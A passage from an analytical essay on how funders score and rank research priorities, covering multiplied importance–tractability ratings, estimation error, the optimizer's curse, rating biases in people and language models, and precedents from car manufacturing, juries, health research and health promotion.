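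Other readers defended the practice. One reported that engineers rarely use the extremes of the scales, so the numbers in practice are less scattered than a count of every possible combination suggests. Another thought that arguments about scoring distract teams from the main purpose of thinking carefully about what could go wrong. A third proposed measuring severity by the cost of a failure and multiplying it by the probabilities of occurrence and non-detection, which would be a correct multiplication and give an expected cost. Wheeler himself thought it useful to go through the list of possible failures before production starts, when there are no data, because this can reveal something the engineers have overlooked.

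The car industry has since replaced the risk priority number. In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that the handbook's "Action Priority" tables would replace the number, and VDA QMC (2023), from VDA's quality centre, lists the same change. The tables assign each combination of the three ratings a high, medium or low priority. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are good enough.

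Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two very different failures that the old number couldn't separate. The first, rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, can kill a customer, but the factory catches nearly every case. The second, rated 3, 8 and 10, often reaches customers but causes only minor annoyance. Multiplying the ratings gives 240 for both. The new tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Even under the old method, manufacturers had to deal with any failure rated 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its number, so the industry had long known that the number was unreliable for the most severe failures.

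A funder could copy part of this solution. A group could list the 25 combinations of importance and tractability in a table and assign each combination one of three priorities. The group would then be deciding directly which combinations deserve a closer look, and three priorities wouldn't imply more precision than the ratings have. But a funder has no reason to give one factor more weight, as car makers do. They put severity first because a lethal failure is unacceptable even when it's rare, whereas leverage depends equally on importance and tractability.

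### Errors in the scores

Even if scores from 0 to 100 were on a ratio scale, they would contain errors. Suppose ratings of importance and tractability are typically wrong by 30 per cent of their value, and the two errors are independent. The error in the product is then about:

√(30² + 30²) ≈ 42 per cent

The total error is 42 per cent, not 60, because the two errors sometimes cancel. If enthusiasm for a subject raises both ratings together, the errors don't cancel, and the total is close to 60 per cent. A third score with the same independent error, perhaps for neglectedness, would raise the total from 42 to about 52 per cent.

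An error of this size makes close comparisons almost worthless. Technical AI Safety's product is 18 per cent higher than Lab Safety Practices'. With independent errors of 30 per cent in all four ratings, and no other evidence, there is about a 61 per cent chance that Technical AI Safety's product is really the larger. For 95 per cent confidence, one product would have to be about 2.7 times the other.

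Errors can also produce most of the spread in a table. If all 21 rated root factors had the same true product, errors of 30 per cent in each rating would typically make the highest product about five times the lowest, which is the range in the Longterm Wiki's table. A fivefold range is therefore weak evidence of real differences, although it doesn't show that the wiki's ratings are pure noise, because nobody knows how large their errors are. Errors also make compression more harmful, because small ones can reorder the list more easily when a rater has squeezed a thousandfold range into a fivefold one.

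### Why the top item tends to disappoint

Because estimates contain errors, a funder who chooses the item with the highest estimate will, on average, choose one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will choose an overestimated option.

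The effect grows with the number of options. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The average is 1.54 for ten options and would be about 2.4 for 76, the number of areas ranked in the 2025 survey.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on the options being equally good. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's. If the estimates are right on average, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

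The winning estimate is less inflated when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case, which an error in their simulation had made too optimistic. If three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the analyst chooses the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average (originally published as 0.22). If they are two standard deviations apart, the analyst chooses the best one 92 per cent of the time, and the excess falls to 0.21.

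Shared errors also make it smaller. If the raters expect advanced AI too soon and so score every item too high, for example, the ranking may still be right, and the mistake doesn't favor the top item.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The less reliable an estimate is, the further it should move. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, they move by the same proportion and stay in the same order, so the funder should still choose the top item but expect less from it. If some are less reliable than others, the order can change.

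The survey's 76 ranked areas average about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Suppose one respondent's rating is typically a point away from an area's true score, and the true scores are typically half a point away from these averages. The best estimate of an area's true score is then 43 per cent of the way from the overall average to the area's own average if three people rated it, and 80 per cent of the way if 16 did.

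| Research area | Ratings of importance and tractability | Published product | Adjusted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge | 3 and 4 | 21.25 | 16.7 |
| Monitoring of agents built on language models | 9 and 9 | 19.70 | 17.6 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 and 16 | 18.59 | 17.5 |

Under these assumptions, monitoring agents ranks first, detecting hidden capabilities rises from sixth to second, and forecasting falls from first to third. The exact figures depend on the assumed spreads, but any adjustment of this kind favours areas that more people rated.

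Ben-Haim objects that analysts may not know where to get the prior expectation. When the list is long, they can partly solve this by estimating it from the list itself, as in the example. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that an article a year later reached much the same solution. But the method can correct only random errors. If specialists in one field all exaggerate its importance, the average of their scores will look reliable and keep most of its advantage after the correction.

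### When a crude score is good enough

Scores are most useful for decisions that don't depend on their exact values. A funder can discard an item that is clearly low on both importance and tractability without deciding whether to multiply or add the scores. In the 2025 survey, the study of how optimisation works in neural networks scored 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. No other ranked area scored lower on either, so it comes last whether the averages are multiplied, added or recoded.

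Scores can also help when someone checks them against results. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), an essay on a project-management blog, accepts that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if their users test the predictions. It criticises common scoring methods because organisations often skip that test. Nobody has yet tested the scores for AI research areas or for the factors in the Longterm Wiki's table in this way.

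As a first screen, a funder could discard the survey areas that average below 3.5 on both questions. This would remove 13 of the 76 without ranking the rest. But three of the 13, including work on the features and circuits inside neural networks, are among the ten areas on which respondents disagreed most. A few respondents may expect a lot from these three areas despite the low averages, and the funder should ask them why before discarding the areas.

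## How people and language models use rating scales

To learn what a rater had in mind, which averages and error bars can't show, psychologists and decision analysts change something that should, or should not, affect a rating and check whether the rating changes. Most of their experiments concern consumer choices, hazards and court cases rather than AI, but they use the same kind of rating.

### Importance ratings that ignore the range

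An attribute's importance depends on how much it can vary, so if its range doubles while the other ranges stay the same, its weight relative to the other attributes should double.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, changed the ranges of attributes and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the ranges had changed. People fell further short when they stated the weights directly as ratios than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compiled results from this and similar experiments on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results fell between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

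The way people are asked for weights greatly affects how sensitive those weights are to range. In two experiments, Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking. By Monat's account, people who rated importance directly scored 0.12 on the index. Those who used swing weighting, which starts from how far each attribute could improve, scored 0.62. Those who said how much of one attribute they would give up for a stated gain in another scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people take account of ranges when the task makes them compare one improvement with another. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found direct ratings significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights.

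Monat shows how this can spoil a decision. A car buyer gives price a weight of 70 per cent, and fuel economy, performance and style 10 per cent each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best in every other respect. If the buyer scores each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the $200 difference in price is scored as the full 10 points. The cheapest car then beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, although hardly anyone would choose it. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights that Monat gives for an index of 0.62, about what swing weighting achieved, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

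When someone rates the importance of a parameter in an AI risk model without being given its range, the rating may therefore describe the parameter's subject rather than any change that could happen to it. In an earlier example, widening a parameter's range raised its swing from 2 to 14 points of risk. A rater who ignores the range would give both versions the same importance. A rater who adjusts for the range, but makes only a third of the required increase, would treat the wider version as three times as important as the narrower one, when it is seven times as important.

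Fischer considered it possible that people have a sensible range of their own in mind and see no reason to abandon it when an experimenter changes the options. That would make range-insensitive ratings less foolish than they look. But von Nitzsch and Weber did not find that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were any better. Private ranges would also make ratings hard to compare. One rater might score the security of AI laboratories with small improvements on current practice in mind, while another might imagine laboratories that no government could break into.

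Monat would keep direct importance ratings but give every attribute a fixed scale, running from the worst level the decision-maker can imagine to the best, regardless of the options at hand. For probabilities, the obvious scale is 0 to 100 per cent. In the worked example, where a is 50 per cent and b is 10 per cent, moving a from one end of the scale to the other changes the risk by 10 percentage points, and moving b changes it by 50. Importance per percentage point has the same five-to-one ratio, so the ratings would be usable if tractability were also in percentage points. Raters would still have to imagine the whole scale, and they may be no better at that than at imagining a swing.

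### When one impression produces both ratings

Multiplying importance by tractability assumes that the two ratings contain different information. They may not if a rater bases both on a general feeling about the subject. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) studied how people rate the risks and benefits of technologies and activities. In earlier surveys, people who thought something was very beneficial tended to think it less risky. In the real world, risk and benefit are more likely to be positively related, because people seldom tolerate something that is dangerous and useless. The researchers suspected that people rated a technology's benefits high and its risks low simply because they liked it.

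In their first study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as pesticides, bicycles and nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. About half had to answer each question within 5.2 seconds, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across people. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

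That result suggests a shared impression but doesn't prove one, because students might have subtracted the benefits from the risks and reported a net figure for both. The second study addressed this by giving students new information. Students at the University of Oregon (213 by one count in the paper, 219 by another) rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again.

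A passage on nuclear power's good safety record lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. The passage contained no information about benefits, but it raised the average benefit rating by almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of passage and technology, changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75.

The halo shows up clearly in averages, but many people's ratings don't have it. The passages moved the target rating in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. Where they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 per cent, and stayed the same in 31 per cent. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* later repeated the second experiment in two studies large enough to detect the effect reliably, and replicated the original finding.

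Importance and tractability are both reasons to support a subject, so the halo would work in the other direction here, with enthusiasm raising both ratings together. Suppose an impartial rater gives subject X 60 for importance and 30 for tractability, and subject Y 50 for both. The products are 1,800 for X and 2,500 for Y, so Y ranks first. An enthusiast for X who adds ten points to each of its scores gets 70 × 40 = 2,800, which puts X first. Adding ten points to only one of X's scores would leave Y ahead.

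In the extreme case, a rater's scores for importance and tractability both reflect only a general impression of the subject, so their product is the square of that impression. Ranking subjects by this product gives the same order as asking the rater how much they like each one. The ranking is least reliable for subjects whose importance and tractability differ, such as work that is important but hard to advance.

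### How to look for a halo in survey data

In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, areas with high average importance also tended to have high average tractability. This doesn't show that raters let one score influence the other, because the more important areas may really be more tractable. Finucane and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating correlations across raters separately for each item. When everyone is rating the same area, differences between areas can't explain why people who rate its importance highly also rate its tractability highly.

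With about five raters per area, a correlation within any one area would mean very little, so an analyst would have to pool the ratings across areas. The analyst could subtract the area's average from each rating and then correct for how generous each respondent is on average. Without the second step, people who give high marks to everything would seem to show a halo effect. If the remaining differences in importance and tractability still rise and fall together across the survey, respondents are probably basing both ratings on a single impression of each area.

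People might also have a good reason to rate an area high on both importance and tractability. Someone who knows of a promising new method may sensibly think both that it would help a lot and that ten million dollars would advance it. An experiment could better show whether one rating influences the other. The organisers could give half the respondents a paragraph on how cheaply a team could make progress in an area, without mentioning the value of that progress, and see whether their importance ratings rise. A simpler precaution is to have different people rate importance and tractability. This prevents one person's enthusiasm from raising both scores before they are multiplied, though it can't remove enthusiasm that the whole field shares.

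### The best evidence for bounded ratings

The strongest experimental case for scores comes from research on American juries. Juries can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, and critics had long complained that the amounts were as unpredictable as a lottery. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein investigated the cause of this unpredictability in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). They had described the same experiment less technically in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). Exxon paid for the study, and the researchers state that the company is not responsible for their conclusions.

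In one study, researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten short descriptions of cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Each description had several versions, 28 in all. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third named an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

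The researchers then simulated juries of 12 by drawing answers at random, and took each jury's median answer as its verdict. They did this twice for all 28 cases, using a new set of juries the second time, and measured how well the two sets of verdicts agreed. They repeated this comparison many times.

| Question put to the jury | Agreement between two sets of juries | Agreement with the median dollar award of all respondents |
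|---|---|---|
| How outrageous? (0 to 6) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| How much punishment? (0 to 6) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| How many dollars? | 0.42 | 0.69 |

More surprisingly, the second column of figures shows that asking 12 people for a punishment rating predicted the whole sample's dollar award better than asking them for a dollar amount. Sunstein and colleagues also fitted a curve that converted punishment ratings into dollars. In 25 of the 28 cases, the converted ratings were closer to the sample's median award than the dollar juries were, and in the typical case the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large.

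Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic respondents also put the cases in almost the same order of deserved punishment, with a median correlation of 0.99 between groups.

The researchers' explanation is that people shared a sense of proportion but had no common unit. Suppose one person gives a case 200 and another gives it 10. If the first then gives a worse case 500, the second will probably give it 25. They agree that it is two and a half times as bad, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20. Psychologists who study loudness avoid this by supplying a reference point, called a modulus. They play a standard sound, tell everyone to call it 5, and ask them to rate other sounds in proportion. Jurors asked for a dollar amount have no such standard, whereas a scale from 0 to 6 with a description at each end gives everyone roughly the same standard.

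This is a serious argument for asking funders' advisers for scores. If ten experts estimate how many catastrophes a research programme would prevent, or how many dollars it would be worth, much of the variation in their answers may come from the unit each has chosen. A rating from 1 to 5 could preserve an opinion about the order that would be lost in the noise of the larger numbers. By the same reasoning, experts who can't agree on any magnitude may still agree on a ranking.

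Small panels would agree less closely. If individual raters agreed as closely as those in the jury study, a standard formula for averages gives an agreement of about 0.77 between two panels of five and about 0.67 between two panels of three. The court cases also differed widely, with average punishment ratings from about 0.5 to 5.1 on the seven-point scale. Most of the research areas in the 2025 survey have averages much closer together, so the same amount of noise would make them harder to tell apart.

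### Why agreement isn't magnitude

Even perfect agreement would show only that the raters use the scale in the same way. To multiply ratings together, a funder also needs to know how many times greater a 4 is than a 2, and the jury study provides good evidence that the ratings don't show this. For two of the cases against large companies, the average punishment ratings were 2.64 and 5.14, a ratio of about two. When people from the same community set dollar awards for the same behaviour, the medians were $200,000 and $2 million, a ratio of ten.

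Both ratios could be wrong. But multiplying the punishment ratings by another quantity assumes the twofold difference without having asked anyone for it. The researchers also had to estimate the curve that converted ratings into dollars from the full sample's dollar answers, because the ratings alone weren't enough to determine it.

Respondents awarded an average of about $1.01 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, but company size had no significant effect on the bounded ratings of outrage or punishment. People apparently considered only the wrong when giving a rating, and thought about the company's resources only when they had to name a sum. Experts who rate tractability may likewise consider how hard a problem is but not how much a given sum would buy, unless the question mentions the sum.

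A whole population can agree on a mistake. Sunstein and colleagues point out that predictable awards can still be too high or too low to deter companies properly. They measured accuracy by distance from the sample's own median, which shows how well 12 people represent 899 but not how well either group judges what punishment is needed. A panel of AI specialists could also share a mistake.

A funder can keep much of the benefit of ratings by giving experts a reference point. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Saks and others in which people who saw typical awards for similar injuries proposed amounts that varied far less. A funder could similarly give experts an estimate of what ten million dollars achieved in one well-studied programme and ask them to judge other programmes as multiples of it. But people who are unsure of a quantity tend to stay close to whatever figure they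 have been given, so a bad reference point would produce answers that agree with each other and are all wrong.

Each respondent in the study judged a first case alone before seeing the other nine. People rated cases nearer the middle of the scale when they saw them alone, and rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder when they could compare them with others. Raters who score subjects one at a time, perhaps while writing a separate page about each, will therefore tend to give ratings that are too close together. To reduce this effect, they should read the full list before scoring.

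### Does a 101-point scale carry more information than a 5-point one?

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but people use few of them. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asks for the percentage chance of future events. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the answers. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) found that each person's rounding habits were fairly stable from 2002 to 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5 per cent did the reverse. Respondents also used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in 5.

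An answer of 50 can mean "exactly even" or "somewhere in the middle", depending on who gives it. The Longterm Wiki's ratings, which are all multiples of five, are ambiguous in the same way.

Rounding loses information when the underlying judgement is good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasters had used whole percentages. The researchers grouped these into two, three or seven categories, to imitate the vaguer language of intelligence reports, and compared their accuracy. Grouping consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the seven categories that American intelligence agencies recommend. The finding didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short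 time horizons, and a broad range of forecasters, not only those with special education or numerical skill, could make distinctions this fine.

The loss from rounding matters more when someone multiplies the answers. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of rounding a famine risk from 12 to 10 per cent, which introduces an error of a sixth into every later step. If a second factor is also rounded down from 14 to 10, the product is 40 per cent too low. The same rounding does far less harm to large numbers, so the fine-grained answers many people give near the ends of the scale are worth keeping.

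Whether the extra digits help depends on how accurate the rater is. Rounding to categories of equal width adds a typical error of the width divided by √12, which is 1.4 points for multiples of five and 5.8 points for five categories of 20 points each. If this error is independent of the rater's own, the totals are:

| Rater's own typical error | Total with multiples of five | Total with five categories |
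|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 15 points | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| 30 points | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Using five categories increases an accurate rater's error by almost half. It adds about 7 per cent to the error of a rater who is typically 15 points out, and it hardly matters for one who is typically 30 points out.

Friedman and colleagues could show that the fine distinctions were real because each forecast could be checked against what happened. An importance score has no such outcome, so nobody can check whether 85 was more accurate than 80. The closest test is to ask the same raters again a few weeks later. If their scores typically move by 15 points, a 0 to 100 scale provides little more information than a 1 to 5 scale would. The longer scale still has a slight advantage, because an analyst can group precise answers afterwards but can't recover detail that the raters never gave. However,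 it may lead readers to treat a gap between 62 and 65 as meaningful.

### Language models as raters

All these experiments studied people, but a language model probably produced most of the Longterm Wiki's ratings. A model may not share every human rating habit, and being able to do arithmetic consistently doesn't show that it is free of them.

A language model produces a rating the same way it produces any other text. It calculates a probability for each possible continuation, and software then picks one. Suppose the probabilities for one question are 40 per cent for a score of 45, 35 per cent for 50 and 25 per cent for 60. The average is about 50, but a table made from a single run might contain any of the three scores, and a 15-point gap is enough to reorder factors with similar products. Repeating the question fifty times takes little compute and would show the average and the spread.

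Fifty runs of one model can't stand in for fifty experts, however, because the runs share the same training. Averaging them removes the variation between runs but not any systematic error, so the runs could agree much more closely than a jury does and still be wrong. Models also learn from text by people who like round numbers, which could be one reason for the multiples of five in the Longterm Wiki's table, though a person filling in the table might well have done the same.

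The experiments on people translate into checks that anyone can run on a model, usually more cleanly, because each question can start a new conversation with no memory of the last answer:

- Ask how tractable a problem is for ten million dollars and then for a hundred million. If the score doesn't rise, it isn't measuring what a stated effort would achieve.
- Ask for importance after a passage that concerns only tractability, as Finucane and colleagues did with risk and benefit. A model that writes both scores in one answer has its first score in front of it when it produces the second, so the two should come from separate conversations.
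- Replace the 0 to 100 scale with 1 to 5, or ask how resistant a factor is to change instead of how changeable it is. The order should stay the same in the first case and reverse in the second.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a model's scores can be expected to match theirs. If five-person panels correlate with each other at about 0.77, as estimated above, then even a rater who knew the experts' true consensus perfectly would correlate with the panels' averages at only about 0.88. A much higher figure should arouse suspicion, because if the panel published its results before the model was trained, they may have been in its training data. Scores can also change with a new release of the model when nothing in the world has changed, so a table of such ratings should name the model, the date and the exact question.

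## How such rankings have fared in other fields

Long before anyone rated the parameters of AI risk models, health researchers, health educators and conservationists were choosing what to change based on how important it was and how easily it could be changed. Some used scores and others used measurements, and in a few cases someone later checked how the choices had turned out.

### Scoring health research

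A popular method of ranking health research is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). Igor Rudan, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, led the method's development in 2005 and 2006 with funding from the World Bank. By his own count in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, researchers have since published more than 200 exercises based on it.

Funders first define the context, such as which population they want to help and how soon. Dozens of experts then propose research ideas, and the organisers merge the duplicates. Finally, the experts judge every idea against a few criteria, working separately so that strong personalities can't sway the rest. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) lists five standard criteria: whether researchers can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective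 treatment or programme, whether health services could deliver it, the most disease it could prevent, and whether it would reduce inequity. The first three are partly about tractability, and the fourth is about importance. Cost is not a standard criterion, though some users add it.

Experts answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave a blank if they don't know enough to judge. The scores are then:

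criterion score = 100 × (sum of the answers) ÷ (number of answers that aren't blank)

research priority score = average of the criterion scores

If 30 experts say yes, 6 are undecided and 4 say no, the criterion score is 100 × 33 ÷ 40 = 82.5. The organisers can also give some criteria more weight than others. In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues (2011) weighted the criteria for 158 questions to reflect the values of a wider group of people. The table shows three of the questions, with an unweighted average and a product added for comparison.

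| Research question | Answerable | Effective | Deliverable | Disease prevented | Equity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops families seeking care? | 89 | 93 | 88 | 57 | 92 | 83.8 | 38% |
| What affects use of the World Health Organization's treatment strategy? | 84 | 87 | 96 | 36 | 83 | 77.2 | 21% |
| Can anyone develop cheap pneumococcal vaccines? | 84 | 85 | 83 | 51 | 75 | 75.6 | 23% |

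The second question has a higher average score than the third but a lower product, because multiplying the scores gives more weight to its low score for preventing disease. The vaccines also rank higher under the published weights, at 12th compared with 16th.

Averaging is hard to defend when the criteria are steps that all have to succeed. An idea with no chance of being answered but perfect marks on everything else would average 80, even though the research could not be done. Some users have noticed this problem, and *A research agenda for digital payments of health workers* multiplies its four criterion scores instead. But each score is a rating from 1 to 5 divided by five, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. An idea that everyone considers hopeless on one criterion therefore keeps a fifth of the total it would have with a perfect rating on that criterion.

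Multiplying the scores would be right if each were the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones have, but a CHNRI score is the share of experts who said yes. An idea scores 100 if every expert gives it a 55 per cent chance of working and answers yes, and zero if every expert gives it 45 per cent and answers no. The criterion for preventing disease shares a weakness with the importance statement in the 2025 AI survey. In an exercise on newborn health, experts said whether a programme could improve health "substantially", but not by how much.

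In 2009, sixteen representatives of funding organisations each divided an imaginary $100 among the top ten research priorities for each of five causes of child death, according to what their organisation would probably fund. Rudan reports that the average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, an eightfold difference. By comparison, the published scores for the top ten pneumonia questions ranged only from 71.9 to 79.7. The dollars measured attractiveness to funders rather than value, so they don't show that the scores were wrong, but the differences between priorities were much larger when people had to share out a fixed sum.

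### How many experts a ranking needs

The newborn health exercise also provided the data for the best-known study of how many experts the method needs. According to *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, the organisers approached 600 experts, and 91 of them scored 205 research questions.

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used these answers to simulate smaller panels. For each size from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 random panels from the 91 experts, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a panel. They then counted how many of each panel's top 20 questions were also in the whole group's top 20. Random scoring would produce about two matches.

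The top 20 questions from a typical panel of 15 experts included 12 of the whole group's top 20. The overlap rose to 15 with 55 experts and hardly increased with larger panels. Across all 205 questions, the correlation between the panel's ranking and the whole group's reached 0.95 with 45 experts. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that a ranking becomes stable with 45 to 55 experts.

The word "settles" overstates the list's stability, because five of the top 20 places could still go to other questions. The researchers acknowledge that their target of 15 was arbitrary. Two separate panels of 55 would also agree with each other less than either agrees with the whole group, because each would have its own sampling errors.

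The number has since become a rule of thumb. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which had 42 scorers, cites evidence that 40 or more are enough for a stable ranking. But in *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities*, Yoshida (2019) repeated the analysis on other exercises and found that the number needed varied so much that she declined to recommend one. A list with a few clear winners needs fewer scorers than a list of items with similar scores, so there may be no number that suits every exercise.

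A panel's makeup can matter more than its size. The 53 newborn health experts based in rich countries and the 38 based in poor or middle-income ones shared only 8 of their top 20 questions. Some of that disagreement is chance, since small groups differ anyway, but Yoshida and colleagues thought that location had a considerable effect. The experts in poor or middle-income countries were more optimistic in general, with a median score of 54 for preventing disease, compared with 32 in the other group. General optimism wouldn't change the order, though, so the groups must also have disagreed about particular questions. The same question still came first in every group the researchers examined.

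### A stable ranking can be wrong

A larger panel gives a steadier ranking, but its members can still make the same mistake, as in the jury study. Yoshida and colleagues say they had no standard for judging whether the experts' opinions were accurate.

They took some reassurance from a related experiment. Rudan, Yoshida and others put questions with known numerical answers to about 200 people who shared a specialism. The group's average was close to the truth on its own subject, less accurate on general knowledge and useless on somebody else's specialism. This supports asking specialists about facts in their field, but gives weaker support for asking them which research will succeed, because predicting what money will achieve in ten years is a different skill from knowing what is true today.

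The pandemic exercise also compared its experts' priorities with ChatGPT's, and the organisers thought the similarities strengthened their conclusions. But language models are trained partly on what researchers write, so the similarities may come from researchers' opinions in ChatGPT's training data.

Very few people have checked what happened after a CHNRI ranking. Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, searched publications, trial registers and funders' websites for work on the top 20 questions from the newborn ranking. They rated uptake as high for eight questions, moderate for eleven and low for one.

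Those figures show that researchers worked on the priorities, but not whether the priorities were right. Testing the ranking would require data on how much work went into the questions near the bottom of the list and how many lives each kind of work saved. Much of the research might have happened without the ranking, especially as nine of the top ten questions concerned better delivery of existing treatments. Rudan, who has more reason than most to defend the method, accepts that nobody has yet compared its results with what would have happened without it.

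### Importance and changeability in health promotion

Health educators have used the same two factors that the Longterm Wiki rates. In Lawrence Green and Marshall Kreuter's PRECEDE-PROCEED model, planners list the behaviours behind a health problem and then the causes of each behaviour. They sort both on a grid by how important and how changeable they are.

| | More changeable | Less changeable |
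|---|---|---|
| **More important** | Main focus of the programme | Try something new, and evaluate it |
| **Less important** | Low priority, unless a visible success would help politically | Leave alone |

The planners get four kinds of advice instead of a ranking based on multiplied scores. For important problems that are hard to change, the advice is to experiment, whereas multiplying the scores would place these problems somewhere in the middle. Green and Kreuter also suggested ways to judge changeability, such as checking whether a behaviour is still new to people and whether earlier programmes have changed it.

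Later writers have asked for more evidence. *Core Processes*, a guide to planning programmes that change behaviour, defines relevance as the strength of the evidence that a cause is associated with the behaviour, and changeability as the strength of the evidence that a programme can change the cause. Where there is little evidence, planners have to rely on theory and expertise. These definitions make the judgements easier to check, but there can be strong evidence for a small effect. A planner who follows them literally will also favour well-studied causes.

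The Potential for Change Index, introduced by Keegan Knittle and colleagues, goes further and calculates both factors from a survey of the people the programme is meant to help. In outline:

index = (best possible score − average score) × strength of association with the behaviour

The first factor is the room for improvement. Suppose a city wants more people to exercise and asks residents about three possible causes, each on a scale from 1 to 7. With invented figures, the results might be:

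| Cause | Average score | Room for improvement | Correlation with exercise | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that exercise is healthy | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Feeling able to fit it into the week | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Having friends who exercise | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The belief that exercise is healthy has the strongest link to exercising, but nearly everyone already holds it, so the city should make exercise easier to fit into people's schedules. A panel that rated importance from general impressions could easily have chosen another health campaign.

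However, the index uses room for improvement in place of changeability, which is slightly different. Room for improvement is how far a cause could move, not how far a given budget would move it. For example, people may have few friends who exercise because friendships are hard to arrange. The association isn't necessarily causal either, since people who exercise regularly may feel able to fit it in because they already do.

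Carlsmith's AI risk model shows how much the first of these gaps can matter. The model has a chain of six premises, and the best possible value of each is zero. The index is therefore 5.1 points for every premise, so it can't rank them any better than elasticity could. It shows that bringing any one premise to zero would eliminate the modeled risk, but not which premise would be easiest to bring to zero.

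During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Determinants of Citizens’ Intention to Participate in Self-Led Contact Tracing* used the index to compare reasons why people might trace their own contacts. It measured stated intentions at a single point in time. *Collecting behavioural data across countries during pandemics* applied the same two tests, association and room for improvement, to social distancing, using self-reported behaviour. Neither study could show whether changing a highly ranked cause would change what people did. In *A lean method for selecting determinants when developing behavior change interventions*, Crutzen and Peters (2023) offer a cheaper version for organisations that can't afford long surveys. They begin by comparing short questionnaires with full ones, which checks the measurements but not the choice of target.

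A city could test the ranking by running a programme aimed at the top-ranked cause in one district and a programme aimed at a lower-ranked cause in another, then comparing how many people exercise in each.

### Turtles and the cost of saving them

In a famous case from conservation biology, a calculation of importance contradicted common practice. In the 1980s, people trying to save loggerhead sea turtles in the south-eastern United States put much of their effort into protecting eggs on beaches. In *A Stage-Based Population Model for Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, Crouse, Crowder and Caswell (1987) examined whether eggs were the best life stage to protect.

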